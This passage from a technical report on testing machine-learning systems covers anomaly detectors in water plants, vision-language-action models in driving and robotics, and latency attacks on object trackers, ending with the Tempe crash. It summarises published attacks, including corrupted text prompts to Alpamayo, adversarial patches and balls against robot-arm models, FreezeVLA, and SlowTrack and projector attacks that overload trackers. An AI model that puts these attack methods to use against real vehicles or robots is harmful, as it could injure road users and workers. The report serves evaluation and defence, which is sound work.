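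Detectors with the same recall can perform very differently. Suppose a test contains ten attacks of 1,000 seconds each, and two detectors each flag 1,200 of the 10,000 attacked seconds, a recall of 0.12. The first flags the first 120 seconds of every attack, so the operator gets a warning each time. The second flags all of one attack, a fifth of another and nothing in the other eight. Under the example requirement, the score must cross the threshold within 7 minutes, so the first detector could pass and the second would fail.

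Point adjustment counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it, so the first detector would have a recall of 1.0 and the second 0.2. This rewards random alarms. A detector that ignores its input and flags 1 per cent of all seconds at random has a 99.8 per cent chance of flagging at least one second in a ten-minute attack. If all attacks last ten minutes and make up 12 per cent of the readings, its adjusted F1 score is about 0.96. The LSTM that Zizzo and colleagues built for SWaT had an F1 score of 0.856 without this adjustment.

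Accuracy is also misleading, because most readings are normal and a detector that never raises an alarm is usually right. When Erba and Tippenhauer fed constant values to the pressure forecaster, its recall fell from 0.28 to zero, but its accuracy fell only from 0.915 to 0.889.

Some published detectors were also tuned using knowledge of the attacks. Jia and colleagues set their alarm thresholds based on which errors coincided with labelled attacks in SWaT. For the pressure forecaster, Erba and Tippenhauer picked the BATADAL sensor that revealed the most attacks, 8 of 14. Engineers at a real plant can't make either choice before the first attack. Published results can also be hard to reproduce. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the rule-based detector without its original code, and could not match its published results on SWaT or WADI.

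In the SWaT recordings, several chemical sensors drifted between the seven days of training data and the four days of test data, so even normal test readings fell outside the training range. Zizzo and colleagues note that some researchers removed this drift by rescaling the test data with its own statistics. For example, if a conductivity sensor averages 250 in training and 270 in the test, subtracting each period's average centers both sets of readings on zero. A live detector couldn't do this because it would need the average of the next four days' readings in advance. Zizzo and colleagues instead dropped the chemical sensors, which avoids the problem but means the detector can't directly pick up changes in the water's chemistry.

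Some flaws in a dataset make a detector look worse than it is. SWaT's labels mark an attack as over when the manipulation stops, although the plant may take much longer to recover. A detector that correctly reports the disturbed state then appears to raise false alarms, and engineers who tune it on these labels will set its thresholds too high. To avoid this, Zizzo and colleagues set thresholds using only periods that began at least ten minutes after an attack.

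Finally, the recordings are too short to test for rare false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, a detector that averages three a week still has a 5 per cent chance of having none in a given week. Seven days without a false alarm on SWaT therefore can't show that a detector meets the example requirement's limit of one a week, and WADI has only 14 days of normal data. BATADAL covers a full year, but its data is simulated and includes pump wear only if someone programs it in. An owner who wants evidence that a detector meets the limit has to run it for months on the plant's own readings, recording its alarms but not yet acting on them.

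## Testing models that turn camera images and text directly into actions

A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes camera images and text and outputs actions or a driving path, whereas motion predictors and plant detectors take short lists of measurements. In a car, it can replace separate perception, prediction and planning software. Most published attacks on such models involve robot arms, and the few driving studies mostly measure something other than crashes.

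### From images and words to a path

The network converts each camera image into a grid of vectors, one for each small square of the picture, and the text into vectors of the same length. A large transformer combines them and produces tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models write. OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, uses some of its tokens as numbers that set the arm's next movement. If 256 tokens covered sideways movements from −10 to 10 millimetres, replacing a token with its neighbour would shift the movement by 0.08 millimetres, while replacing the first token with the last would shift it by 20 millimetres. A tester therefore has to measure the movement, because the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to the harm.

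Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes two stages. A language decoder writes the reasoning one token at a time, and an action decoder then generates a sequence of actions by diffusion, which means starting from random numbers and refining them in steps. With $v$ for the images, $t$ for the text, $r$ for the reasoning and $\tau$ for the path,

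$$p(r \mid v,t)=\prod_i p(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1},v,t), \qquad \tau = g(v,t,r)$$

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a slight change in the input can alter a whole sentence. Suppose a model gives "slow" a probability of 0.52 and "keep" 0.48 as the first word of its reasoning. If a disturbance reverses these probabilities, and the model picks the likelier word, it switches from slowing down to keeping its lane.

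In a car with separate prediction and planning software, a tester who sees needless braking can check whether the predictor forecast a lane change or the planner left too little room. A vision-language-action model may produce no forecast, in which case the example requirement's 20-centimetre limit on the forecast could not be applied. Its limits on braking and collisions would still apply.

The attacker's options also differ. In the Apolloscape tests, the attacking driver controlled 12 numbers, within the car's physical limits. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains 6.2 million numbers, and a poster can carry any pattern a printer can produce. The poster's size and position, the light, and the camera's viewing angle limit this attack. The threat model also has to specify whether the attacker can alter the text input, or the image data after it leaves the camera.

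### Corrupted text in a driving model

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo by corrupting only the text input. It changed capital letters, scrambled words and inserted wrong characters, as a faulty speech or text interface might. The attacker can submit inputs and see the model's reasoning and path, but knows nothing about its internals.

To score the reasoning, they used a language model to split each explanation into four parts: the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action. The language model then rated how far each part had moved from the explanation for the clean text. For the path, they measured how much the corruption added to the error:

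$$e = \text{ADE}(\tau', \tau^{\text{true}}) - \text{ADE}(\tau^0, \tau^{\text{true}})$$

Here $\tau'$ is the model's path when the text is corrupted, $\tau^0$ is its path when the text is clean, and $\tau^{\text{true}}$ is the recorded path. If the average displacement error (ADE) rises from 0.9 to 2.1 metres, $e$ is 1.2 metres, which exceeds the 1-metre threshold.

This open-loop test used 195 recorded scenes and up to 100 corrupted texts for each. In the closed-loop test, the model drove 50 clips in a simulator and received one randomly corrupted text at each step. An attack on the path counted as successful if, for at least four steps in a row, the car was on average at least 0.5 metres further from its recorded position than in the clean run.

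| Successful attacks | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning as a whole, open loop | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Path, open loop | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Reasoning, closed loop | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Path, closed loop | 72% | 48% |

Alpamayo 1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and was more robust in every row. The study's headline figure for reasoning, 89 per cent, is an open-loop rate for one of the four parts. The study's closed-loop figures for reasoning are uncertain, because the appendix gives 78 to 90 per cent for Alpamayo 1 under what appears to be the same criterion.

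Chance may account for some of the successes. An open-loop attack counts as successful if any of the 100 texts passes the threshold. If each text had only a 1 per cent chance of doing so, 63 per cent of scenes would still count as successes. In the closed-loop test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation of a clean run because the simulator varies from run to run, but they don't report how often the difference between two clean runs would count as a successful attack.

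An attacker may not be able to alter the text. Alpamayo 1's standard text is an instruction to write out its reasoning and then a path, and a carmaker could store such an instruction where no passenger or speech recogniser can change it. Navigation commands, which Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts, are a more plausible target. Corrupting them changed the reasoning in 36.3 per cent of scenes and the path in 12.4 per cent.

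Well-formed text with a harmful meaning had little effect on Alpamayo 1. The path error was 0.84 to 0.88 metres, slightly below the 0.93 metres for neutral text. The model seems to depend more on whether the text looks familiar than on its meaning.

This suggests that cleaning up the text before the model reads it could work as a defence. The researchers' filter converts everything to lower case, removes stray characters and replaces each misspelt word with the nearest one from a short list. It adds almost no delay, and it cut the attack success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 83.6 to 42.8 per cent. The remaining successes could come from words that the filter restored wrongly or from ordinary variation in the model's answers. A short word list suits a fixed instruction, but it could cause the filter to replace an unfamiliar street name with a different one. The researchers did not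 test the filter against an attacker who knows how it works.

### When the reasoning and the path disagree

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the written reasoning and changes in the path. The reasoning often changed while the path barely moved, and some large path errors occurred when the reasoning had barely changed. An engineer may therefore miss a bad path when reading the reasoning, and an explanation read after an incident could mislead an investigator.

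Their open-loop collision estimates, which check planned paths against the recorded positions of other road users, are consistent with this. The collision rate rose by 5.8 percentage points to 15.6 per cent in successful attacks on Alpamayo 1's path, but fell by 0.9 points in successful attacks on its reasoning as a whole.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same family of models. Both work for NVIDIA. They added noise, fog and lighting changes to the camera images of 1,996 scenes and compared each result with the model's output for the clean images. When the explanation changed by even one word, the path moved 5.3 times as far as when it stayed the same (21.8 metres against 4.1). These distances combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path:

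$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{64} \lVert \tau'_i - \tau^0_i \rVert^2}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a typical shift of 2.7 metres per point when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Noise and fog alter the images, which affect both the reasoning and the path, so the reasoning and path can change together without one causing the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measure how far the path moved, regardless of whether it moved towards or away from the true path. Under the heaviest noise, the explanation changed in 52.7 per cent of scenes, but the ADE rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The model still produced a path when they suppressed the reasoning altogether. Allowing the reasoning reduced the error by 11.8 per cent on average, so the reasoning seems to help the model without fully determining the path.

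Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose monitoring the model's reasoning while the car drives. Their own comparison needs a clean image of the same scene, which a car in fog does not have. A monitor would have to compare explanations from successive moments or different cameras, but those also change for good reasons, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

### Patches and objects in front of robot arms

Few attacks on vision-language-action models target the text. Most use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that a computer search has designed to disrupt the model's reading of the image. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses only the encoders, the parts of the model that convert images and text into vectors. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and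 colleagues, 2026) builds each patch from only the first frames of a task. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a pattern on a ball with a 3-centimetre radius and uses the same ball for many tasks and two models. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead makes nearly invisible digital changes to every camera frame.

| Attack | Test | Attacker's access | Task success, before → after |
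|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from the encoders | Simulated, OpenVLA | Encoder parameters | 75% → 0% |
| Patch from the encoders | Simulated, π0 | Encoder parameters | 85% → 54% |
| Patch from the first 30 frames | Simulated, OpenVLA | Model internals | Not given → 19% |
| Patch from the first frames | Physical arm, OpenVLA | Model internals | 72% → 12% and 58% → 8% (two tasks) |
| Patterned ball | Simulated, RDT and π0 | Model outputs | Down by 31 to 40 points |
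| Patterned ball | Physical arms, RDT | Model outputs | 43% → 18% |
| Patterned ball | Physical arms, π0 | Model outputs | 60% → 28% |
| Change to every frame | Simulated, OpenVLA | Image encoder and camera data | 77% → about 0% |

A patch can do harm just by covering part of the view. In simulated tests by Xu and colleagues, a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25 to 47 per cent, and π0's from 15 to 19. The physical studies report no comparison with a blank card or a plain ball, so their results don't separate the effect of the pattern from that of an unexpected object. But the random patch's effect on OpenVLA in simulation was less than half the 50- to 60-point drop in success on the physical arm, so the pattern probably caused most of that drop.

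Xu and colleagues use "model-agnostic" in their title to mean that their method works on models of different designs. They still made separate patches for each of the three models they tested. An attacker needs the encoder's parameters but not those of the much larger network behind it, so keeping only the larger network secret would not stop this attack.

An attacker can also succeed after seeing only the start of a task. Wang, Han and colleagues needed about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card to compute a patch, which someone then has to print and place, so a real attacker would probably watch one run and disrupt a later one. This is feasible in a factory that repeats the same task all day. With 10 frames instead of 30, the average failure rate in simulation fell from 81 to 59 per cent. Both figures include tasks that OpenVLA would have failed anyway.

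Yang and colleagues needed no access to the models' internals, but their search took about a week of running the models in a simulator. In a cluttered simulated scene with changing light, the ball reduced the success rate from about a third to almost zero. Because the models already did poorly in that scene, the near-zero result does not necessarily mean the ball had a larger effect there than on a clear table. The effect on physical robots was about four fifths as large as in simulation. The ball also had less effect when fewer cameras could see it. In simulation, the success rate fell by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see the ball and by 14 to 19 when only one could.

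Zhang, Tao and colleagues changed no pixel by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels, and random noise of the same size did almost no harm. But the attacker has to alter every frame after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the model, and someone with that much access to a robot may have easier ways to stop it. Other attacks freeze a model's actions, which disrupts its timing rather than causing wrong movements.

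Simple image filters hardly helped against printed patches. In tests by Wang, Han and colleagues, the average failure rate was 81.0 per cent without a filter, 80.2 per cent with blurring and 79.2 per cent with JPEG compression. Xu and colleagues had more success retraining OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same vectors with and without a patch. Failures under their own attack fell from 100 to 66 per cent, while failures without a patch rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. An older patch attack, which they had not used in the retraining, still caused failures in 78 per cent of runs. These failure rates leave a robot hardly protected, but retraining is a reasonable starting point because it does little harm to normal operation.

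### Why a road differs from a tabletop

A patch usually fills much more of a robot's view than a roadside poster fills of a car's. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the patch covered 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 5 per cent of the area. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed a one-square-metre patch on a simulated bus shelter. Ten metres before the crosswalk, the patch spanned 5 to 7 per cent of the image's width, or less than 1 per cent of the image's area if the patch appears square. A patch beside a robot can also stay in view for the whole task, while a car passes a poster within seconds.

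Training may matter too. Xu and colleagues noticed that their patches looked like robot arms, and suggested that the encoders had become too sensitive to the arm that appears in nearly every training image. Driving data have no such arm, but a driving model could be too sensitive to something else, such as brake lights or lane markings. Driving models also often use several cameras, and having several helped the robots when only one camera could see the ball.

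Other differences make driving more dangerous. A robot that misses a bottle can often try again, and the benchmarks count running out of time as a failure even if the robot did no damage. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres during one second of wrong output. The robot results are a good reason to test driving models against posters and objects, but an 80 per cent failure rate at moving bottles can't be converted into a crash rate.

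### From path errors to crashes

In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for a recorded scene, but the car never follows it. A large error late in that path might do no harm on the road, because the car would replan before reaching it, while a small error can grow. If a model drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second without correcting, its average displacement error over a six-second path is only about 30 centimetres, but after 20 seconds the car is 2 metres off course, more than half a lane width.

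A car can deviate from its path in a closed-loop test without crashing. In *ReasonBreak*, the attacks made the car deviate enough to count as a success in 36 of 50 clips (72 per cent), but added only about three or four collisions on Alpamayo 1. The success rate also depends heavily on the threshold, and fell to 32 per cent when the required extra deviation rose from 0.5 to 3 metres. The collision count is closer to what a safety case needs, but 50 clips are too few to estimate the collision rate well. Four collisions in 50 clips are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 19 per cent.

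Fernandez and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to test three models that describe the scene and recommend an action in words. They designed one patch to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and another, on a billboard, to make them recommend turning into a barrier. The attacker could query the models but not inspect them. Under attack, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without an attack. The bad advice typically lasted for six to eight frames, half a second apart, which is long enough to matter if a car acted on it. These are rates of unsafe recommendations, not collisions, and an emergency brake or a separate planner could still have prevented a crash.

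*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to testing a complete system. It attacks SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving, in closed-loop runs on the Bench2Drive benchmark and records how often different kinds of failure occur along the route. It also tests whether image changes designed for SimLingo mislead TransFuser, a driving model with a different design, and vice versa. Because these changes are meant to be imperceptible, a carmaker should check whether an attacker could make them from outside the car before treating the results as evidence about attacks that use posters.

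A tester could apply the example requirement to such a model by driving the same simulated routes with no poster, with an ordinary advertisement and with the adversarial pattern, and counting collisions and needless hard braking in each case. Repeating the runs without a poster would show how much the results vary by chance. The tester would need about 200 independent runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 2 to 8 per cent.

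## Testing whether inputs can delay or stop the model

An accurate forecast still fails if it arrives after the planner has acted. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a September 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, uses the term "latency attack" for an input designed to increase a model's computing time, energy use or response time. Some of these inputs leave the prediction unchanged, so a tester who measures only accuracy would miss them.

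A timer on the model's output detects only slow computation. Testers have to check separately for data that reaches the model at misleading times and for outputs that arrive on time but instruct the system to do nothing.

### Designs whose computing time depends on the input

Many sequence models do the same amount of work whatever values they receive. For example, a plant's autoencoder multiplies the same matrices whether a tank is full or empty, and a recurrent network repeats the same arithmetic at every step. So on ordinary hardware, an intruder can't slow these models much by falsifying readings.

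Object trackers are more exposed. A tracker links the objects detected in each camera frame to those it already follows, and so builds the histories that a motion predictor needs. Many trackers compare every existing track with every new detection, which takes 400 comparisons for 20 tracks and 20 detections but 50,000 for 500 tracks and 100 detections. They also keep a lost object for a while, because a pedestrian may only have walked behind a van. If a tracker keeps lost objects for $R$ frames and accepts at most $D$ detections per frame, the number of tracks $M$ can grow towards

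$$M_{\max} \approx R\,D$$

With a limit of 20 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, an attacker could therefore create up to about 600 tracks.

An early-exit network saves time by stopping as soon as an intermediate layer gives a confident answer. Suppose a network has ten blocks that take 4 milliseconds each, and 80 per cent of frames exit after three blocks while the rest run through all ten. The average time is 17.6 milliseconds, but an input that prevents an early exit takes 40. Gu and colleagues report that an attack called DeepSloth removed 90 to 100 per cent of the benefit of early exits. When engineers split such a network between a small device and a cloud server, the attack raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one image dataset and from 7.4 to about 11 on another.

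Models that generate text take longer to run when their output is longer. In one study that the survey covers, changing a single character or token increased the processor time of three translation systems by 85 to 3,153 per cent. In another, altered images made the output of four vision-language models about eight times as long. Driving models that generate reasoning as text, such as Alpamayo, could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. If each token took 10 milliseconds, lengthening the reasoning from 20 to 160 tokens would delay the planned path by 1.4 seconds.

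### How extra objects break a 100-millisecond cycle

Suppose a car has 100 milliseconds to process each frame. Detection takes 35 milliseconds, prediction 33 and planning 12, which leaves 20 for tracking. Gu and colleagues give timings for a tracker called ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. It took 3.27 milliseconds with an average of 20.5 tracks, and 139.90 milliseconds when an attack raised the average to 1,677.7. A straight line through these two points gives

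$$t_{\text{track}} \approx 1.6 + 0.0824\,M \ \text{milliseconds}$$

| Tracks | Tracking time | Whole cycle | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 ms | 83 ms | 17 ms |
| 200 | 18 ms | 98 ms | 2 ms |
| 300 | 26 ms | 106 ms | −6 ms |
| 1,678 | 140 ms | 220 ms | −120 ms |

The cycle misses its deadline at about 220 tracks. The real curve probably steepens as tracks accumulate, in which case the limit would be somewhat higher.

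Fake objects can also slow the predictor if the tracker passes them on. With SHARP's running times, 48 convincing fakes added to 16 real road users would add 24 milliseconds to prediction and about 4 to tracking. The cycle would then take 111 milliseconds, although the tracker itself was still fast. (The timings come from different computers, so a developer would have to measure them again on the car's own hardware.)

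Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the increase in the share of missed deadlines under attack as a difference, not a ratio, because a well-designed system normally misses almost none. They also suggest measuring the longest run of consecutive misses and how long the system takes to recover. At ten frames per second, a tracker that remembers lost objects for 30 frames could stay overloaded for up to three seconds after the attack ends.

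### SlowTrack and SlowPerception

Early latency attacks on cameras made the detector produce many fake boxes, but most detectors cap the number of boxes they pass on. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) targets the tracker instead. It alters video frames so that fake objects appear in one region of the image after another, and each batch starts new tracks. The objects reappear just before the tracker would delete their tracks, so the tracks accumulate. The attacker must know the detector completely and alter the digital images, but doesn't need the tracker's exact settings.

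In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the digital changes with patterns from a projector that costs about $500. They projected the patterns onto surfaces in car parks and filmed them from the viewpoint of a car making a U-turn or a left turn. They processed the video on three computers with different graphics cards.

| Attack | Tracker | Time per frame under attack |
|---|---|---|
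| SlowTrack, digital | SORT | 0.8–1.1 s |
| SlowTrack, digital | FairMOT | 1.7–1.8 s |
| SlowTrack, digital | ByteTrack | 0.6 s |
| SlowTrack, digital | BoT-SORT | 3.2–4.1 s |
| SlowPerception, projector | SORT | 1.3–1.7 s |
| SlowPerception, projector | OC-SORT | 0.8–1.1 s |
| SlowPerception, projector | BoostTrack+ | 3.7–5.7 s |

The ranges cover three graphics cards: a Titan V, an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 3090. On the 2080 Ti, SlowTrack raised the time for SORT from about 21 to 1,082 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel 32 metres. The projector attack caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, 99 per cent of it in the tracker. When the researchers adapted SlowTrack for the projector, the delay was only about 0.3 seconds, so an attack that causes long delays with digital inputs won't necessarily do so in the physical world.

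Both studies estimated the danger by adding the delay to driving software in a simulator. In the SlowTrack tests, the car crashed in 95 per cent of 80 runs, and never without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives 70 per cent, but its detailed results average 95.) The simulated car received only the delay, so the result isolates its effect. A real attack would also corrupt the tracks. Gu and colleagues report that a standard tracking score fell from 57 to 1 under SlowTrack, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal this attack too.

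SlowPerception's 97 per cent figure combines collisions with failures to stop at a stop sign, although the survey calls it a collision rate. In the lane-change scene, the car collided in 28 of 30 runs, or 93 per cent. The simulated cars drove at 25 to 35 mph, but the delays came from manoeuvres in car parks. At higher speeds, a car would pass the projected pattern sooner, so fewer fake tracks might accumulate.

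The threat model in the example requirement doesn't cover either attack, because its attacker is a driver who can move one real car but can't create objects. A developer who wants protection against projectors or altered images has to include an attacker who can use them.

### Doubts about practicality

Independent tests have cast doubt on the older attacks that overload the detector's filter for overlapping boxes. Gu and colleagues describe EVADE, a study by Monteuuis and colleagues that tested four of these attacks on 15 versions of the YOLO detector. The attacks did not transfer between versions or model sizes, and patterns meant to work on any image failed when the dataset changed. The researchers calculated that an attacker could not create enough boxes to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when the filter ran on a graphics card. On an ordinary processor, the attacks could add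 as much as two seconds of delay with YOLOv5 but less than half a second with YOLOv8, which produces fewer candidate boxes.

These findings don't rule out attacks on trackers, which retain objects from frame to frame. But a later tracker attack, TrackFlood, also depended heavily on the size of the image change. With changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, one pattern applied to every image slowed a ByteTrack system at most 1.47-fold, and the system still met every 33-millisecond deadline. Changes of up to 32 levels slowed another tracker 13.5-fold and made it miss every deadline.

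None of the perception attacks compared in the survey was evaluated in a full on-road test. There is strong evidence that some trackers can become dangerously slow, but weaker evidence that an outsider could cause this in a moving car. The crash rates could also change depending on how the car responds to late data, since slowing down after a missed deadline is safer than driving on.

### Data that arrive at misleading times

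A model that computes quickly can still be wrong if it uses the wrong recording times for its data. A car at 10 m/s covers 1.5 metres between two position readings taken 150 milliseconds apart. If the predictor uses an interval of 100 milliseconds instead, it calculates a speed of 15 m/s. In the example water plant, where the level rises by 3 centimetres a minute, a reading that arrives five minutes late understates the current level by 15 centimetres.

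Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, studied a related weakness in detectors that monitor industrial network traffic. These detectors often divide traffic into fixed windows and summarise each one. For example, a detector might treat five packets in a two-second window as suspicious. An intruder who sends six packets, at 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 seconds, would be flagged. If the intruder sends the last three half a second later, each window contains only three packets and the detector does not flag either one. The researchers call this a Phantom State attack, because the detector reconstructs a state that did not occur. The intruder only needs to control the timing of their own packets and never queries the detector.

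The results varied widely across 14 attack categories in two datasets. When the researchers allowed shifts of up to one second, 85 to 96 per cent of the previously detected windows in one denial-of-service category escaped detection. In four categories from the other dataset, almost none did. Some windows escaped because the attack had emptied them, leaving the detector nothing to classify. The detectors were two kinds of decision-tree model and a small neural network, each using five summary figures per window. The study therefore shows a weakness in how software groups data, but doesn't measure how a sequence model would respond.

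If the sensor includes the time in the authenticated message, the receiver can recognise the late tank reading as old and reject it. An authentication code without a timestamp would not be enough, because an old reading is still genuine. Timestamps require synchronised clocks, and strict age limits would also discard useful data whenever the network was slow.

Timestamps would not stop a Phantom State attack, since the intruder actually sends the packets at the altered times. A better check compares the packets' timing with the expected timing. In tests on one category, Ennaji and colleagues found that 92 per cent of attacked traffic evaded this check when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34 per cent did when shifts could reach one second. However, smaller shifts also move fewer packets into another window.

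### A model that answers on time but stops acting

Some vision-language-action models have a token that ends a sequence of actions or tells the robot to do nothing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for small image changes that make a model choose this token whatever instruction it receives. They optimised each image against 20 instructions at once, repeatedly replacing words in the instructions with synonyms to find wordings that resisted the attack.

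The attack froze the models in 76.2 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 59.8 per cent for π0 to 95.4 per cent for OpenVLA. Random noise almost never froze π0 or SpatialVLA, the third model tested, but froze OpenVLA in 8.3 per cent of cases. The attacker had full access to the models and could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. All the tests used simulated robot tasks, so the freeze rate doesn't show how often a car would stop responding.

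Gu and colleagues don't count this as a latency attack, because the model does no extra computation. The consequences depend on what the machine does without a new command. A robot arm that stays still may be safe, but a car travelling at 30 m/s that holds its speed and steering could leave its lane or hit stopped traffic. A closed-loop test should include scenes that require braking or steering, and count how often the model commands neither.

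### Limits on computation and what they lose

A tester can search for slow inputs in the same way as for inputs that cause wrong forecasts, but neither search can establish the worst case. If the software limits the number of objects, the tester can also fill the tracker with artificial tracks up to that limit and time it. The test should run on the vehicle's own computer, with its other software active, and record the longest time as well as the average. The deadline for an early-exit network needs to allow enough time to run every layer, even though the average run is shorter.

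A cap has to limit the input to a slow stage, because a cap on the output may come too late to reduce the work. In the EVADE tests, lowering the detector's output limit from 300 boxes to 10 cut the number of boxes from 152–300 to 6–8. However, the software applied this limit after comparing all the candidate boxes, so the filter did as much work as before. The limit means fewer detections reach the tracker, but fake tracks can still accumulate over many frames.

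In the worked example, a cap of 200 tracks would keep the cycle at about 98 milliseconds. But the cap may drop a real pedestrian, especially if the software keeps the most confident detections and the attacker's fake objects score higher. Giving priority to objects near the car's path would help, unless the fakes appear there too. Deleting lost tracks sooner also reduces the load, but the predictor would then have no motion history for a pedestrian who reappears from behind a van.

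TrackShield, a defence described in the survey, limits the number of tracks and detections that enter each matching stage. It sets each limit at the 99th percentile of normal counts, so about one normal frame in 100 would exceed it. Those frames are likely to come from crowded streets, where losing track of a pedestrian matters most. In one test, the limits on matching held, but an earlier stage that compares objects' appearance still became slow. Limiting individual stages therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole cycle meets its deadline.

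Software can stop a text-generating model after a fixed number of tokens. Asking the model to be brief may shorten its answers but doesn't guarantee a limit. A token limit could cut off the reasoning before it mentions a hazard, so a developer should test the path the model plans when it reaches the limit, as well as the time saved.

A watchdog timer covers delays that the caps miss. It triggers a fallback unless the main program resets it at regular intervals. It should run independently of the model's computer so that an overload can't delay it too. A short limit triggers the fallback after harmless delays, while a long one lets the car travel further on old information. An attacker who can slow the model can also force the car to stop by repeatedly triggering the watchdog.

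A watchdog that checks only whether messages arrive would not detect a frozen model or an old reading in a new message. It could also check the age of the data and whether the vehicle is making progress, but a lack of progress could also mean that the car is waiting for a pedestrian.

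## Measuring behaviour when conditions differ from training

A motion predictor can forecast badly on a road that differs from those in its training data, even when no attacker is involved and it meets every deadline. A plant's detector has the same problem as the plant ages. To measure the effect, a tester needs data from conditions absent from the model's training data.

### Three kinds of change

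If $x$ is the model's input and $y$ the outcome it should predict, the training data follow a distribution with two parts:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The distribution $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. If only $p(x)$ changes, the model receives new inputs, but what it learned about the old ones is still correct. If $p(y \mid x)$ changes, a familiar input leads to a different outcome. The system's own actions can also change either distribution.

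| Change | Car | Water plant |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The traffic lights of a whole district go dark | A storm brings twice the usual inflow |
| Changed relation | In a new city, drivers who slow at a junction often go first instead of giving way | A worn pump delivers 8 litres a second at a speed that used to deliver 10 |
| Effect of the system's own actions | Driverless taxis stop and block one another | Operators lower a tank's target level after an alarm, and the plant enters a state absent from the training data |

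Adding examples of new inputs to the training data usually helps, but it may not be enough if the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. A detector trained on equal amounts of data from before and after the pump wore out would predict a flow of about 9 litres a second, which is wrong for both periods, unless another input, such as the pump's age, distinguishes them. Recorded data can't show how other drivers or a plant would react to a new model's actions, so that requires a closed-loop test.

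A tester can't tell from a higher error in a new city which kind of change caused it. The tester can look for scenes from the training city and the new one with nearly identical inputs. If the outcomes differ consistently, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

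The software forecast each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. The class usually determined a goal. For example, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

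| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moves along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moves along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
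| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves along the car's lane |

Suppose a pedestrian is 5.0 metres to the left of a car's path and, half a second later, 4.3 metres. She is moving sideways at 1.4 m/s and will reach the path in about three seconds. If the software discards the first position, it can't calculate her speed. In the Tempe crash, the software restarted the pedestrian's position history each time it changed her classification, so between changes the history was too short to show that she was crossing.

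A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would probably have left enough room to stop. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact, based on the speeds in the NTSB timeline. It needed about 42 metres to stop, given the software's limits on braking and on how quickly braking could increase. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. It then suppressed braking for a second, a delay designed to avoid reacting to false alarms, before beginning only a gradual slowdown.

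The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

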